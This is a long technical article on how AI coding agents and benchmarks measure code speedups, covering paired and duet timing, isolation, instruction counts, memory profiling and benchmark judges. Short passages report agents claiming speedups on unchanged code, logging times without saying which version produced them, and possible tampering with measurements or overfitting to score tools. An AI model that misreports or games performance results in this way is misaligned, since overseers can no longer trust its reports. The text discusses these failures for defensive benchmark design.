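At a correlation of 0.9, the comparison takes 10 pairs of runs (20 runs in total) and less than four minutes. The formula treats the noise level as known. An agent that has to estimate it from the same pairs needs about 12 pairs.

Pairing gives no benefit when the two runs in a pair have no disturbance in common. A quiet machine has little shared noise to cancel. On a busy one, a one-second burst may hit one 10-second run and miss the next. Running the versions on different machines also removes the correlation between paired runs. The correlation can be negative if one run leaves the processor hot and slows the next. An agent can test whether pairing helps by running A/A pairs and checking whether their differences vary less than the differences between randomly matched runs.

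These numbers assume roughly normal noise and a comparison of means. With normal noise, a Mann–Whitney test needs about 5% more runs, and comparing medians needs about 57% more. When rare slow runs dominate the noise, both can need fewer runs than comparing means.

The number of runs also depends on the minimum gain the agent wants to show. If the true gain is 2%, showing that it exceeds 1% takes four times as many runs as showing that it exceeds zero, because the effect to detect is half as large. An agent with dozens of ideas can use a few rounds to discard the edits that are clearly slower and run the full comparison only on the rest.

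### Testing a small data set

The following invented timings come from six rounds on a machine whose speed drifts.

| Round | Old version (seconds) | New version (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.02 | 9.71 | 1.032× |
| 2 | 10.41 | 10.10 | 1.031× |
| 3 | 11.20 | 10.93 | 1.025× |
| 4 | 10.74 | 10.48 | 1.025× |
| 5 | 10.13 | 9.84 | 1.029× |
| 6 | 9.90 | 9.68 | 1.023× |

The Mann–Whitney test ignores the rounds and compares every old timing with every new one. The old version is slower in 25 of the 36 comparisons, and this count is the test's statistic, *U*. If the versions were equally fast, *U* would average 18 and would differ from 18 by at least 7 about 31% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

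Yet the new version was faster in all six rounds. If each version were equally likely to win a round, one of them would win all six only about 3% of the time (2 in 64). The Mann–Whitney test does not detect this because the drift between rounds is larger than the gain. An agent that alternates its runs but uses an unpaired test loses most of the benefit of pairing.

A bootstrap interval also estimates the size of the gain. The agent draws six speedups at random from the table's last column, and it may draw the same one more than once. It calculates their geometric mean, which is the sixth root of their product, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here the estimate is 1.027× and the interval runs from about 1.025× to 1.030×. If the agent resampled the old and new timings separately, the interval would run from about 0.98× to 1.08×.

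Bootstrap intervals from so few rounds tend to be too narrow. A standard *t* interval for the same speedups, which accounts for the small sample, runs from 1.023× to 1.031×.

Both methods show whether the timings differ, but not why. A different compiler setting or a favourable memory layout could also make the new version faster in every round. Alternating between the versions doesn't remove either effect, because each affects the same version in every round. Building both versions with the same compiler settings prevents the first problem, and testing several link orders can expose a layout effect.

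### Running both versions at the same time

Duet benchmarking takes pairing further by running the old and new versions simultaneously on one virtual machine. In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020) used machines with two virtual CPUs and confined each version to its own CPU. A synchronisation barrier made both versions start each repetition together, so a burst of outside interference should affect both.

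For each repetition, they divided one version's time by the other's. They averaged these ratios within each run and calculated a bootstrap interval from the run averages. If the interval included 1.0, they treated the versions as equally fast.

In A/A tests on several clouds, duet benchmarking gave intervals that were on average 5 times narrower than those from randomly interleaved runs for a set of Java and Scala programs, and 37 times narrower for the SPEC CPU 2017 suite. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so random interleaving would need about 25 times as many runs to narrow its intervals fivefold. However, each duet needs twice the processor capacity.

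The researchers also tested whether the simultaneous start caused the improvement. When they shuffled the data so that each ratio compared times from unrelated repetitions, almost all of the advantage disappeared. On a private cloud with no competing work, shuffling made almost no difference, as the formula for pairs predicts. They analysed the interleaved runs without pairing them, so pairing neighbouring runs might have given part of the same gain.

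Duet benchmarking can understate a large speedup. Suppose the old version takes 2 seconds alone and the new one takes 1 second, and running them together makes both three times slower. The new version finishes after 3 seconds. By then the old version has done half its work, and it completes the rest alone in 1 second, for a total of 4 seconds. The measured speedup is 4/3, or about 1.33×, instead of 2×. Bulej and colleagues call this an extreme case and suggest repeating the shorter program until the longer one finishes.

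The method also assumes that interference slows both versions equally. This may not hold if one version mainly waits for the disk while the other mainly calculates, a difference that a successful optimisation can create. Programs that need every core are also a problem, because each version would get only part of the machine. Duet benchmarking is therefore best for detecting small changes, and a separate measurement can establish the size of a large one.

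### Where isolation failed to help

Two versions that run at once can also disturb each other. *Investigating the Impact of Isolation on Synchronized Benchmarks* (Japke, Hamdan and colleagues, November 2025) compared three ways to isolate them. The first combines core pinning, which restricts each version to certain processor cores, with Linux's limits on memory and other resources. The second is Docker, a widely used container system that builds on the same Linux mechanisms. The third uses Firecracker microVMs, which are small virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel.

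The researchers ran two identical copies of a flight-booking service on a Google Cloud machine with six virtual CPUs. For five minutes of each half-hour experiment, a noise generator occupied the processor with up to 60 threads. They measured four types of request at six noise levels, which gave 24 comparisons for each setup. Because the copies were identical, every significant difference was a false positive.

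In the table, the first number comes from a bootstrap interval and the second from the Mann–Whitney test, both at the 99% confidence level.

| Isolation | False positives outside the noisy period | During the noisy period | Over the whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
| Core pinning | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Docker containers | 4 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Firecracker microVMs | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

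Docker did worse than no isolation over the whole experiment, and most of its errors appeared even without the noise generator. The cause is unclear, since Docker relies on the same mechanisms as core pinning. By the Mann–Whitney test, microVMs gave as many false positives as no isolation during the noisy period. Core pinning gave none, but oddly, three noise threads disturbed its measurements more than 60 did.

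Japke and colleagues recommend isolation by any of these methods except Docker. Their evidence for core pinning during noise is fairly good, but the differences over whole experiments amount to one to three comparisons out of 24, and the duet without isolation was already right in 23. The four request types shared the same experiment, so one bad half-hour could have produced several of Docker's errors. The study covers one application on one cloud and only competition for processor time, so it doesn't show that containers distort timings in general.

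### The safeguards in SWE-fficiency and FormulaCode

SWE-fficiency runs its tasks in Docker containers. Ma and colleagues build the container images in advance so that no worker installs software while another is timing code. Each worker gets four virtual CPUs and 16 GB of memory, taken from the part of the machine's memory closest to its cores. Docker's background services run on separate physical cores.

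The core assignment could weaken this protection. The four virtual CPUs in a group belong to four different physical cores. If each core provides two virtual CPUs, a second group could use the other one on each of those cores. The workers are fully separate only if those other virtual CPUs stay idle, and the paper's main text does describe each worker's cores as exclusive.

The benchmark also runs each repetition in a new process that starts from the same state, so an agent's code can't store an answer during the first repetition and return it in the rest.

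The benchmark accepts a task only if the reference patch saves more than two standard deviations of the running time. Unlike a significance test, this rule uses the spread of single runs, which doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. If timings have a standard deviation of 5%, a patch that saves 8% fails even after a thousand runs. The rule excludes some real gains in noisy tasks, but in the remaining tasks a few runs can detect the reference patch's effect.

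FormulaCode has 957 tasks from 70 projects, with an average of 265 timed workloads each. It uses airspeed velocity (asv), a tool that many scientific Python projects use to track their speed. The tool warms up each workload and then takes 2 to 40 measurements, stopping when the estimate is steady enough. It can also alternate rounds of the two versions if the user enables this.

When each version has at least seven runs, asv counts a workload as changed only if the Mann–Whitney p-value is below 0.002. With fewer runs, the p-value can't get that low. With five of each, for example, the two-sided p-value is at least 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every run of one version is faster than every run of the other. With fewer than seven runs, asv instead requires that the two versions' 99% confidence intervals not overlap.

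A strict threshold is necessary because a task enters the benchmark if the human expert's patch significantly speeds up just one workload. With 265 independent workloads, a patch that did nothing would have about a 23% chance of qualifying through a false speedup. Sehgal and colleagues tested a correction that requires stronger evidence when a task has more workloads. It removed 35 of the 957 tasks and none of the 108 they used to evaluate agents, so few tasks probably qualified by chance. The correction doesn't protect against a change in the machine's speed, which could make many workloads look faster at once.

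Scoring lacks one of the protocol's safeguards. The benchmark measures the original code, then the expert's version, then each agent's version, each in a fresh container on the same Amazon instance. This keeps the processor model constant, but because the versions run one after another, a slow spell could lower one agent's score and leave the others unchanged, as in Abedi and Brecht's comparisons.

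### Dedicated hardware, cost and realism

A dedicated machine removes interference from other users' workloads, but not all noise. In one Java benchmark that Bulej and colleagues give as an example, the gap between the fastest and slowest average times was about 16% of the mean on an idle dedicated server and about 150% on a public cloud machine.

Whether a steadier machine is worth its price depends on the size of the gain to be detected. In Pastel's figures, GitHub's shared machines have a coefficient of variation of 2.66% and CodSpeed's dedicated ones 0.56%, at four times the price per minute. By the formula for independent runs, detecting a 2% change takes 28 runs of each version on GitHub's machines and one or two on CodSpeed's, but a Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level needs at least four runs of each version. If both machines run the program equally fast, four runs on CodSpeed's cost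 as much as 16 on GitHub's, so CodSpeed's are cheaper for detecting a 2% change.

For a 10% change, four runs are enough on either machine, so the shared one costs a quarter as much. For the 2% change, the dedicated machine is cheaper without pairing, but with pairing at a correlation of 0.5, the shared machine needs only 14 pairs and becomes slightly cheaper.

Large projects may not have enough dedicated machines. Bulej and colleagues estimate that testing five changes a day to GraalVM, a platform for running Java and other languages, on 60 workloads would take 3,000 machine-hours a day, or 125 machines running around the clock. At the $0.04 an hour they paid for some of Amazon's spare capacity in 2019, these tests would cost about $120 a day. They suggest using the cloud to find suspicious changes and dedicated hardware to measure those more precisely.

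A gain measured on a quiet server may not help users, because production machines are noisy too. An edit that stores a large table of results may be faster when no other program is using the cache and slower when other programs fill it. Conversely, an edit that uses less memory may help more on a crowded machine than on a quiet one.

The objection is a good reason to test under realistic load, but it doesn't justify timing the old version in a quiet hour and the new one in a busy hour. An agent can first confirm on a quiet machine that an edit has an effect, then compare both versions again while a competing program runs. Bulej and colleagues did this with pairs of artificial programs, where one did exactly twice as much work as the other. Under load from a simulated business application, the measured ratio fell slightly below 2, most clearly for the program that depended on main memory.

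## Counting instructions and analysing memory instead of relying on the clock

When running times vary by 5%, an agent needs about 392 timings of each version to detect a 1% change reliably. It can often avoid most of these timings by measuring something that other customers' programs on the same machine barely affect, such as how many instructions the program executes or how often it requests memory. One measurement of each version may then be enough. But both counts can fall while the program gets slower.

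### How a simulated processor counts

Valgrind is a free set of tools that run a compiled program on a simulated processor. One of them, Callgrind, counts the instructions that each function executes. According to Valgrind's *Callgrind*, the tool's manual, a function's self cost covers its own instructions, and its inclusive cost adds those of every function it calls. If a function executes 1 million instructions itself and calls a sorting routine that executes 50 million, its self cost is 1 million and its inclusive cost is 51 million. The agent should therefore look for a way to sort faster or less often.

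Callgrind can also simulate a first-level and a last-level cache. At each memory access, it looks for the data in the simulated first-level cache and, if they aren't there, in the last-level one. It counts a miss for each cache that lacks the data, then updates the simulated contents.

Other workloads on the same machine can slow the simulation, but they don't affect the simulated cache or the instruction count. This is why CodSpeed's hundred simulated runs on one machine gave identical results. Across its ten GitHub jobs, one of which ran on a different processor, the coefficient of variation was at most 0.5%. Pastel's figure for ordinary timings on GitHub's machines was 2.66%, but it came from different benchmarks.

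The main disadvantage is that programs often run tens of times slower under Callgrind. If a 10-second program runs 50 times slower, simulating both versions once takes about 17 minutes, while timing each version 392 times without Callgrind would take more than two hours.

### From counts to an estimated time

CodSpeed uses a modified version of Callgrind and converts its counts into a time. CodSpeed's *What is CPU Simulation?* gives the formula:

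cycles ≈ instruction cycles + (first-level misses × cost of reaching the next caches) + (last-level misses × cost of reaching main memory)

estimated time = cycles / fixed clock frequency

Fetching data takes 10 to 40 cycles from the next caches and more than 100 from main memory. The estimate uses a constant clock frequency, so a hot or busy processor doesn't change it.

Until August 2026, CodSpeed's formula treated every instruction as taking the same time, so replacing a division with a much faster multiplication showed almost no gain. Version 5 weights each instruction by its measured time on real processors (CodSpeed, 2026). The company says its estimates now match real hardware much more closely, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures. Because the new formula would make every program's speed appear to change, CodSpeed does not compare version 5 results with older ones.

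Version 5 can also subtract the time a program spends in its memory allocator, which varies between systems. That makes results steadier, but an agent trying to reduce allocations should leave the option off, because it hides part of the gain.

Callgrind extends the cache simulation of Cachegrind, another Valgrind tool. That tool's manual, *Cachegrind*, describes the simulation as basic and unlikely to match a modern machine, and recommends reading the real processor's counters with a tool such as Linux's perf. But many rented virtual machines don't expose all of those counters, and other workloads on the same hardware can cause more real cache misses by filling the shared cache. The instruction count is therefore the most dependable part of CodSpeed's estimate.

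### Where counts mislead

A vector instruction processes several numbers at once. Replacing eight ordinary multiplications with one vector multiplication cuts the instruction count sharply but saves little time if the program is waiting for data.

Counting instructions can also reveal a problem that analysing memory use would miss. In the llama.cpp run, the agent's first version of one fusion saved a pass over the data but didn't make the program faster. According to SkyPilot, the agent concluded that its new loop handled one number at a time, while the original passes used vector instructions. A rough count that ignores loop overhead gives about 9 instructions for every eight numbers in the original and about 40 in the new loop. After the agent rewrote the fusion with vector instructions, it still had no clear effect on its own.

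Instruction counts can mislead an agent that parallelises code. Suppose a program executes 8 billion instructions on one thread in 4 seconds. Dividing the work among four threads adds 0.4 billion instructions for coordination, which raises the count by 5%, but the program finishes in just over a second. An agent that rejected every edit with a higher count would discard this one. Valgrind runs only one thread at a time, so the simulation can't show how long threads would wait for each other. Callgrind can count the atomic instructions that threads use to coordinate, which at least shows where to look for these waits.

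A program executes almost no instructions while it waits for a disk, so an instruction count misses most of the delay. CodSpeed also leaves system calls, which are requests to the operating system, out of its estimate. Reading a file in one large request instead of a thousand small ones can therefore save a lot of time but barely change the estimate. Scherer's one-second pause wouldn't show up either, so an agent testing a counting script needs to add a loop that does real work instead of a pause.

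The simulated cache approximates an AMD processor from about 2002. It ignores misses in address translation, which slowed the matrix multiplication that Frachtenberg and colleagues tested. By default it also ignores prefetching, in which a processor fetches data early because it predicts a program will need them. SkyPilot's agent gained nothing by trying to load some attention data early, because the processor was already doing so. An agent guided by simulated misses could waste many edits on delays that the real processor already hides.

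CodSpeed's formula has no term for mispredicted branches either. A processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses several cycles when the prediction is wrong, so code without branches may execute more instructions and still run faster.

Simulated results can also change when an edit moves code and data in memory without changing the code's behaviour. Even a longer file name can slightly change the number of simulated cache misses.

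### An example: fewer instructions, more time

Suppose a program calls a function 100 million times, and each call needs the result of the previous one. The function calculates its answer in 40 instructions. An agent replaces the calculation with a table of stored answers. Each lookup takes 10 instructions but reads from a random position in the table.

The example below compares a 1 GB table, where every read goes to main memory, with a 16 KB table that fits in the first-level cache. Each instruction counts as one cycle, a first-level miss as 20 and a last-level miss as another 100.

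| | Calculation | 1 GB table | 16 KB table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Cycles spent on cache misses | 0 | 12 billion | 0 |
| Total cycles | 4 billion | 13 billion | 1 billion |
| Time at 3 GHz | 1.33 s | 4.33 s | 0.33 s |

Both tables cut the instruction count by 75%, but the large one makes the program more than three times slower, while the small one makes it four times faster. An agent that looks only at instruction counts can't tell them apart, but the simulated cache misses show the difference.

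Even the full estimate can be wrong, because the formula counts the delay from each miss separately. If the calls didn't depend on each other, the processor could wait for several reads at once. Overlapping four reads would cut the large table's delay from misses from 12 billion cycles to 3 billion, and the program would run as fast as the original. The agent has to time the program to find out whether this happens.

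### Four kinds of memory measurement

**Allocation counts and bytes.** A program allocates memory when it requests a block to hold data, such as a new list. Allocating the block and later freeing it both take time. In a sample report from Memray, a memory profiler for Python, one test made 33,929 allocations totalling 24.4 MiB (Galindo Salgado and Wozniski, 2026, *memray 1.20.0*).

**Peak and retained memory.** In the same report, peak memory use was only 10.4 MB because the program freed blocks as it ran. Peak use determines whether a program fits within a container's memory limit. An object's retained memory is the memory the system could free if that object disappeared. An index of a few kilobytes can retain 500 MB if it holds the only references to large results.

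The heap is the memory where a program keeps the objects it creates. A **heap snapshot** lists these objects and the references between them. In languages such as Java, a garbage collector frees only objects that the program can no longer reach from its roots, such as global variables. If memory use keeps growing, the snapshot might show that a global variable refers to a cache, which refers to a finished request, which refers to a 20 MB image. The agent can then change the code to remove finished requests from the cache.

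**Memory traffic** is the amount of data that moves between the processor and main memory. A program that allocates one 1 GB array and reads it 100 times makes one allocation but moves about 100 GB. Multiplying simulated last-level cache misses by the size of a cache line gives a rough estimate of this traffic. With 64-byte lines, 10 million misses correspond to 640 MB.

### Which memory results are repeatable

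| Measurement | Repeatable on a noisy machine? | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation count and bytes | Usually, with one thread and fixed input | Random hash seeds, file order, library versions |
| Retained memory at a fixed point in the program | Usually | Background threads, entries that expire after a set time |
| Peak memory | Sometimes | Garbage collection, thread timing |
| Memory the operating system has assigned | Less often | When the allocator returns unused memory |
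| Garbage-collection pauses | No | Anything that slows the processor |
| Achieved memory bandwidth | No | Neighbours' memory traffic |

Thread timing can double a program's peak memory use. If two threads each briefly need 1 GB, the peak is 2 GB when they need it at the same time and 1 GB when they don't. The timing of garbage collection also affects the peak, since unused objects count towards the heap until the collector removes them.

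Timing can also affect memory use through the allocator. CodSpeed cites jemalloc, a widely used allocator that returns unused memory to the operating system after a set time, such as 10 seconds. If another workload on the same machine slows the program down, jemalloc may return the memory at a different point in the program's execution.

An agent should measure memory and running time in separate runs, because recording every allocation slows the program. mew's *Memory profiling* describes a Python benchmark tool that does this automatically.

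### What memory analysis says about a timing gain

An allocation count gives a rough check on a measured speedup. Suppose an edit removes 100,000 allocations and each one takes about 50 nanoseconds, so the edit directly saves 5 milliseconds. If a 10-second program then appears 3% faster, the allocations account for only 5 of the 300 milliseconds. The rest could come from less garbage collection or better use of the cache, but noise is a more likely explanation until the agent has repeated the comparison.

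Memory traffic can set a firmer limit, as the llama.cpp run shows. To write one token, the program has to use nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. In SkyPilot's experiment these take up 606 MiB, or about 0.635 GB, which is far more than the processor's cache can hold. The program therefore reads them from main memory again for every token:

memory traffic = 0.635 GB per token × 49 tokens per second ≈ 31 GB per second

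SkyPilot rounds this to 30 GB per second and says it is close to the machine's limit. Rearranging the equation gives the highest possible speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

SkyPilot doesn't give a figure for the bandwidth limit. The fastest text generation it reports on this type of machine is 52 tokens per second, which requires about 33 GB per second. If that is the limit, a program running at 49 tokens per second can't get more than about 6% faster while reading the same weights.

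Faster arithmetic can't help because the processor calculates while it waits for the next weights, so the time per token depends on whichever is slower, the arithmetic or the reading. Reading the weights takes about 19 milliseconds at 33 GB per second. If the arithmetic takes 12 milliseconds, halving it to 6 still leaves 19 milliseconds per token. This fits the agent's first arithmetic edits, whose measured gains were all below 1%. The agent could have made this calculation before writing any of them.

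Processing a prompt is different because many tokens can share one reading of the weights. At 241 tokens per second, a 512-token prompt takes about 2.1 seconds, while reading the weights once takes about 0.02 seconds. Arithmetic limits the speed here, so the same kind of edit might help.

The calculation is approximate because each token uses only a small part of the model's input vocabulary table, and the program also reads stored results for earlier tokens. The limit also depends on the machine. The optimised program's 99 tokens per second on ARM correspond to about 63 GB per second, roughly twice the rate on x86. Other workloads on the same machine can use up part of the memory bandwidth, so the agent should measure the available bandwidth in the same session, for example by timing a program that only reads a very large array.

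The bound doesn't rule out SkyPilot's headline gain of 15%, because that comparison started from an unusually slow baseline of 41 tokens per second. A larger gain would have to come from shrinking the weights. Storing them in 20% less space would raise the maximum speed by 25%, but it could also change the model's answers, so the agent would have to check their quality.

### Fewer allocations in Liquid

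Shopify's Liquid turns templates into web pages by parsing each template, then rendering it with data such as product names. In the title of his pull request, which Willison quotes, Lütke reports "53% faster parse+render, 61% fewer allocations". "53% faster" is ambiguous, but SkyPilot describes it as a 53% cut in running time, which is a speedup of about 2.1×.

The pull request contains 93 commits. In one change, the agent replaced Liquid's general text scanner with a direct search for single bytes, which cut parsing time by about 12%. In another, it stored the text forms of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, so Liquid no longer creates 267 strings each time it renders the benchmark's pages.

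The second change would be hard to detect by timing. If allocating each string takes about 100 nanoseconds, the agent saves 27 microseconds. In a later Liquid pull request, cpakman (2026) measured about 1,557 microseconds for rendering, so the saving would be less than 2%. The allocation count, however, falls by 267 no matter how busy the machine is.

Fewer allocations don't explain the whole speedup. Searching for bytes directly also takes less computation than matching patterns, even if the number of objects stays the same. cpakman's change cut allocations by 15% and total time by 12%, but rendering became only 3% faster. Most of the saving came from parsing, where the new code replaced pattern matching with table lookups.

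Ordinary noise could hardly produce a 53% fall in running time, and the allocation count is separate evidence that the program does less work. Neither result shows that other Liquid templates would gain as much. Lütke himself said the changes were probably somewhat overfitted, meaning they may suit the benchmark better than real websites.

### Profilers that agents can query

Many profilers present their results as interactive charts, which agents can't easily use. Posit's *Introducing debrief* (2026) describes a package that creates a text version of one such chart, a flame graph showing where an R program spends its time.

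Memray can print its main statistics in a terminal or write them as JSON, which scripts can read. Bloomberg's *Changelog* (2026) shows that these statistics have included peak memory since August 2025. Memray can also list temporary allocations, which are blocks of memory that the program frees soon after requesting them and might be able to reuse. Its tree report is less suitable for agents because it has been interactive since 2023.

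Tests can also enforce memory limits. With Memray's plugin for pytest, a Python testing tool, a developer can make a test fail if it allocates more than, say, 24 MB. Since July 2026, according to pytest-memray's *Release History* (2026), the plugin can also fail a test if objects the test created survive after it ends. An agent's loop can then reject an edit that makes the code leak memory, just as it rejects one that makes the code return wrong answers.

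Other profilers let the agent query profiling data. JProfiler, a commercial profiler for Java, connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving agents access to tools. Its maker, ej-technologies, writes in its documentation, *MCP server*, that an agent can take a heap snapshot of a running program, list the objects that retain the most memory, and follow the references that keep them in memory. hotpath's *AI-powered Rust profiling* describes a similar connection that gives agents allocation figures for each function in a Rust program. Agents can also use SQL to query recordings of a program's activity in Google's Perfetto, as Perfetto's *Cookbook* explains.

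The evidence for the benefits of these connections is mostly vendors' claims. ej-technologies' *JProfiler, the #1 Java profiler for your AI agent* says that an agent without runtime data can only guess at performance problems, and that comparing profiles from before and after a fix proves the fix worked. The page gives no measurements of whether agents produce faster code with the tool.

The company has tested whether agents use the tool correctly. Kegel (2026), in *Making the JProfiler MCP Server Robust for Weaker Models*, gave four models eleven tasks, such as finding a memory leak, and ran each task five times. A run passed if the agent called the expected tools and based its answer on the recorded data, but the agent didn't have to make any program faster. After the company rewrote the tool's instructions and error messages, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 55 runs, up from 38, and the cost of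 its runs fell from $13.21 to $3.13. The other three models had each already passed at least 52.

Even with a profiler, another workload on the same machine can cause a 10% difference in running time between a profile taken before an agent's edit and one taken after. Differences in allocation counts or retained memory are more trustworthy, as long as both runs did the same work.

### Count to screen and explain, time to confirm

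Instruction counts are most useful for choosing which edits to time and for explaining the results. The final decision on an edit must depend on running time, because that is how long users wait, however many instructions the program executes. The two results together suggest what to do next.

| Instructions or allocations | Running time | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The program does less work | Confirm with new timings and keep |
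| Lower | No clear change | The program is waiting for something else, or the gain is too small to time | Calculate the memory limit, or test with other small edits |
| Lower | Higher | More cache misses or less parallel work | Discard if new timings agree |
| Unchanged | Lower | Noise, a different machine, a lucky memory layout or less waiting | Repeat on one machine and check disk use and threads |
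| Higher | Lower | More parallel work, fewer cache misses or fewer mispredicted branches | Confirm with new timings and keep |

An agent shouldn't discard an edit just because its counts rise. If the purpose of the edit is to use more threads or reduce waiting, the agent should go straight to timing.

Counts also help with gains that are too small to time individually. With 2% noise, the two-sided test behind the figure of 392 timings needs about 700 runs of each version to detect a 0.3% gain. If an agent finds ten edits that each remove a little work, it can time them together. Ten 0.3% gains add up to about 3%, which takes only about seven runs of each version to detect. The combined timing won't show whether one of the edits made the program slower, but the agent can use the simulated cache misses to decide which to test separately.

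## Whether written guidance and better tools help agents measure

To measure speedups well, an agent has to take the same precautions on every edit, often for hours. A developer can write the precautions into the agent's prompt, build them into a tool that runs the comparison, or leave the official measurement to a judge that the agent can't alter. The table shows how each aid deals with common errors.

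| Error | Written instruction | Comparison tool | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing all the old runs before all the new ones | Helps if the agent follows it | Prevents it whenever the agent uses the tool | Can keep it out of the score, but not out of the agent's own tests |
| Timing the baseline on another machine | Can require a new baseline | Can refuse the comparison | Prevents it if the judge times both versions together |
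| A bug in the timing script | Can require a check against the benchmark's own output | Replaces many scripts with one, whose own bugs affect every result | May reveal it when the two results disagree |
| Choosing the luckiest of many edits | Can require a retest | Can count the edits and retest the winner | Doesn't prevent it if the score is the best of many submissions |
| Testing work that hardly matters to users | Can name a better workload | Doesn't prevent it | Helps only if the judge's workload is realistic |
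| Tampering with the measurement | Doesn't prevent it | Helps only if the agent can't edit the tool | Prevents most of it |

Most of the evidence about these aids is indirect, because researchers and companies usually introduced them together with other changes.

### An agent that kept trusting fast runs

In the BOXBOX study (November 2026), Tan and colleagues let agents rewrite their own scaffolds while they worked. One agent tried to speed up SUM, a library that processes batches of text. Several of its edits seemed to help, but the gains disappeared under more careful measurement. Reviews of its work included warnings about warm-up effects and run order. Later, a single fast run again made an edit look promising.

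The next review added a rule to the agent's main prompt for gains about as large as the noise. The agent must keep an unchanged copy of the project, warm up both versions the same way, and alternate between them in fresh processes. It must also check that their outputs match and compare the medians and the spread. Before submitting a tiny gain, it must confirm that its local test measures the same work as the judge's.

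The agent had worked out much of the protocol for fair comparisons from its own mistakes, but the earlier warnings hadn't prevented the last mistake. The study doesn't report how many wrong decisions the new rule prevented.

Another agent applied the same lesson while trying to make CCC, a C compiler, compile the database program SQLite faster. One edit appeared to save 9.4% when the agent timed the compiler with and without it in separate batches. When the agent alternated between the two versions, their median times were nearly identical. It added this alternating comparison to its benchmark script and used it to reject several other edits. It went on to cut the official compilation time from 6.321 to 5.792 seconds, or about 8%.

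### A safeguard with its own bug

Enforcing a rule can also go wrong. In a separate part of the study, a program revised the scaffold in advance, using records of agents working on training tasks. Some agents had measured apparent speedups in code they hadn't changed or had already restored. Others had recorded a fast time without noting which version of the code produced it.

The program therefore added a check that blocked submissions unless the agent had recorded which versions it compared, at least three timings of each, and proof that the output was correct. The median gain also had to be at least 5% of the baseline time or twice the measured noise, whichever was larger.

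In one four-hour test run, the check looked for the agent's code in the wrong folder and blocked 473 submission requests over about 3 hours and 46 minutes. The agent kept trying to repair its evidence, which couldn't help because the fault was in the check.

The 5% minimum would also have ruled out some useful edits. The CCC agent's first official improvement, for example, was 3.6%, from 6.321 to 6.095 seconds.

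### How much the self-revised scaffolds gained

The main experiment used 50 test tasks from PerfRace. Every agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, started with the same scaffold, and had four hours per run. Tan and colleagues ran each method three times on each task.

| When the scaffold changed | Speedup after four hours | Average model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.44× | $23.22 |
| Before the test, based on other tasks | 1.28× | $24.56 |
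| Between attempts at the same task | 1.54× | $12.98 |
| During the task, at the agent's request (BoxBox) | 1.70× | $16.43 |

A BoxBox agent asks for a review by calling a tool. A supervising program then pauses the task and starts a separate session, in which the same model reads the record of the work so far. The reviewing model may edit the scaffold but not the project. If the new scaffold loads correctly, the agent continues with its conversation, files and terminal intact. If the scaffold doesn't load correctly, the supervising program restores the old one. The five reviews in a typical run took about 2% of the time and 14% of the model cost.

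The speedup after four hours was 18% higher with BoxBox than with the frozen scaffold. The experiment doesn't show how much of that difference came from better measurement. In a collection of 620 scaffold updates, agents also changed how they waited for long commands, shortened their conversation history and recovered from crashed terminals. Any of these changes could have left more time or money for useful edits.

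The researchers tested two features of BoxBox separately, on 14 of the tasks. The full system reached 1.58×. Scheduling a review every 30 minutes, instead of letting the agent choose, reduced this to 1.51×, and limiting which parts of the scaffold the agent could edit reduced it to 1.35×. Neither test isolates the measurement rule. Researchers could isolate it by adding only the rule to one copy of the frozen scaffold and only the alternating comparison tool to another, then running both on the same tasks.

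### How PerfRace checks its timings

An agent builds each PerfRace task, and a person reviews it. The agent first runs the unmodified project repeatedly on the same input to find crashes and changing outputs. It then chooses the workload size, the warm-ups and the number of repetitions, aiming for at least three seconds per timed run. The coefficient of variation must be below 10%. Before approving the task, the reviewer checks that fresh builds give the same verdict on correctness and that the timings are stable.

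Of the 100 tasks, 99 measure wall-clock time. The coefficient of variation was below 2% in 20 of them, from 2% to 6% in 64, and from 6% to 9% in the other 15. The remaining task measures "gas", the Ethereum network's measure of the computation a transaction requires. Its result was the same in three containers, at 874,508.

These checks remove very noisy tasks, but small gains remain hard to detect. If a task's timings have a coefficient of variation of 6% and the judge measures each version five times, the judge can reliably detect only differences of about 11% or more.

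The judge accepts the speedup it measures without a significance test, and an agent's score is its best correct result so far, so lucky noise can inflate the score (the winner's curse). If each official result has 2% noise, the best of ten equally fast submissions will appear about 3% faster than it is, which is far too little to explain BoxBox's 18% lead. Each evaluation also uses some of the agent's four hours, typically about five minutes for the unmodified project, which discourages agents from resubmitting the same code.

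The timing of the best results also suggests real progress. Of 264 runs with an unchanged scaffold, 228 beat the baseline, and these typically reached their best result after 88% of the available time. If the submissions were evenly spaced and only noise decided which one scored best, the typical best result would come about halfway through.

### The judge in HPCAgent-Bench

Budanaz and colleagues published HPCAgent-Bench in October 2026. Its 722 tasks are numerical routines, or kernels. Of these, 262 test how well an agent can restructure loops, 179 come from scientific computing and 281 come from machine learning. The agent can usually call a score tool while it works. The tool and the final grading generate their test inputs from different secret numbers, so an answer that suits only the tool's inputs gains nothing.

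For the final grade, the judge times the old and new versions five times each on four inputs. If the new version isn't significantly faster or slower, the judge resets the result to 1.0×. It reset only 215 of 8,764 correct results, so nearly all the correct answers differed clearly in speed from the baseline.

The significance test is more lenient than its threshold of 0.1 suggests, because the judge first compares the medians and then tests only for a difference in the direction they show. With five runs of each version, it would report a false speedup or slowdown on about 15% of inputs for two equally fast programs. These errors should usually be small, and they go in both directions, so they partly cancel when the judge averages over four inputs.

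During the experiments, the agents relied on a score tool that was less careful than the final grading. It used one input and reported the fastest of five runs, so a single run that was fast by chance could misdirect the search.

An outside judge can also test whether a gain depends on one machine. The researchers graded the loop answers again on a computer with a different processor and GPU. They left out answers with device-specific code, which excluded 29% of the C answers. Of the rest, 93% to 99% were still correct, depending on the language, and the fastest answers on one machine were mostly the fastest on the other (rank correlation of at least 0.84).

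Judges need testing too. When the team adapted tasks from existing benchmarks, it found 18 that had accepted an answer which ignored its input.

### Why 40 kernels reveal only large effects

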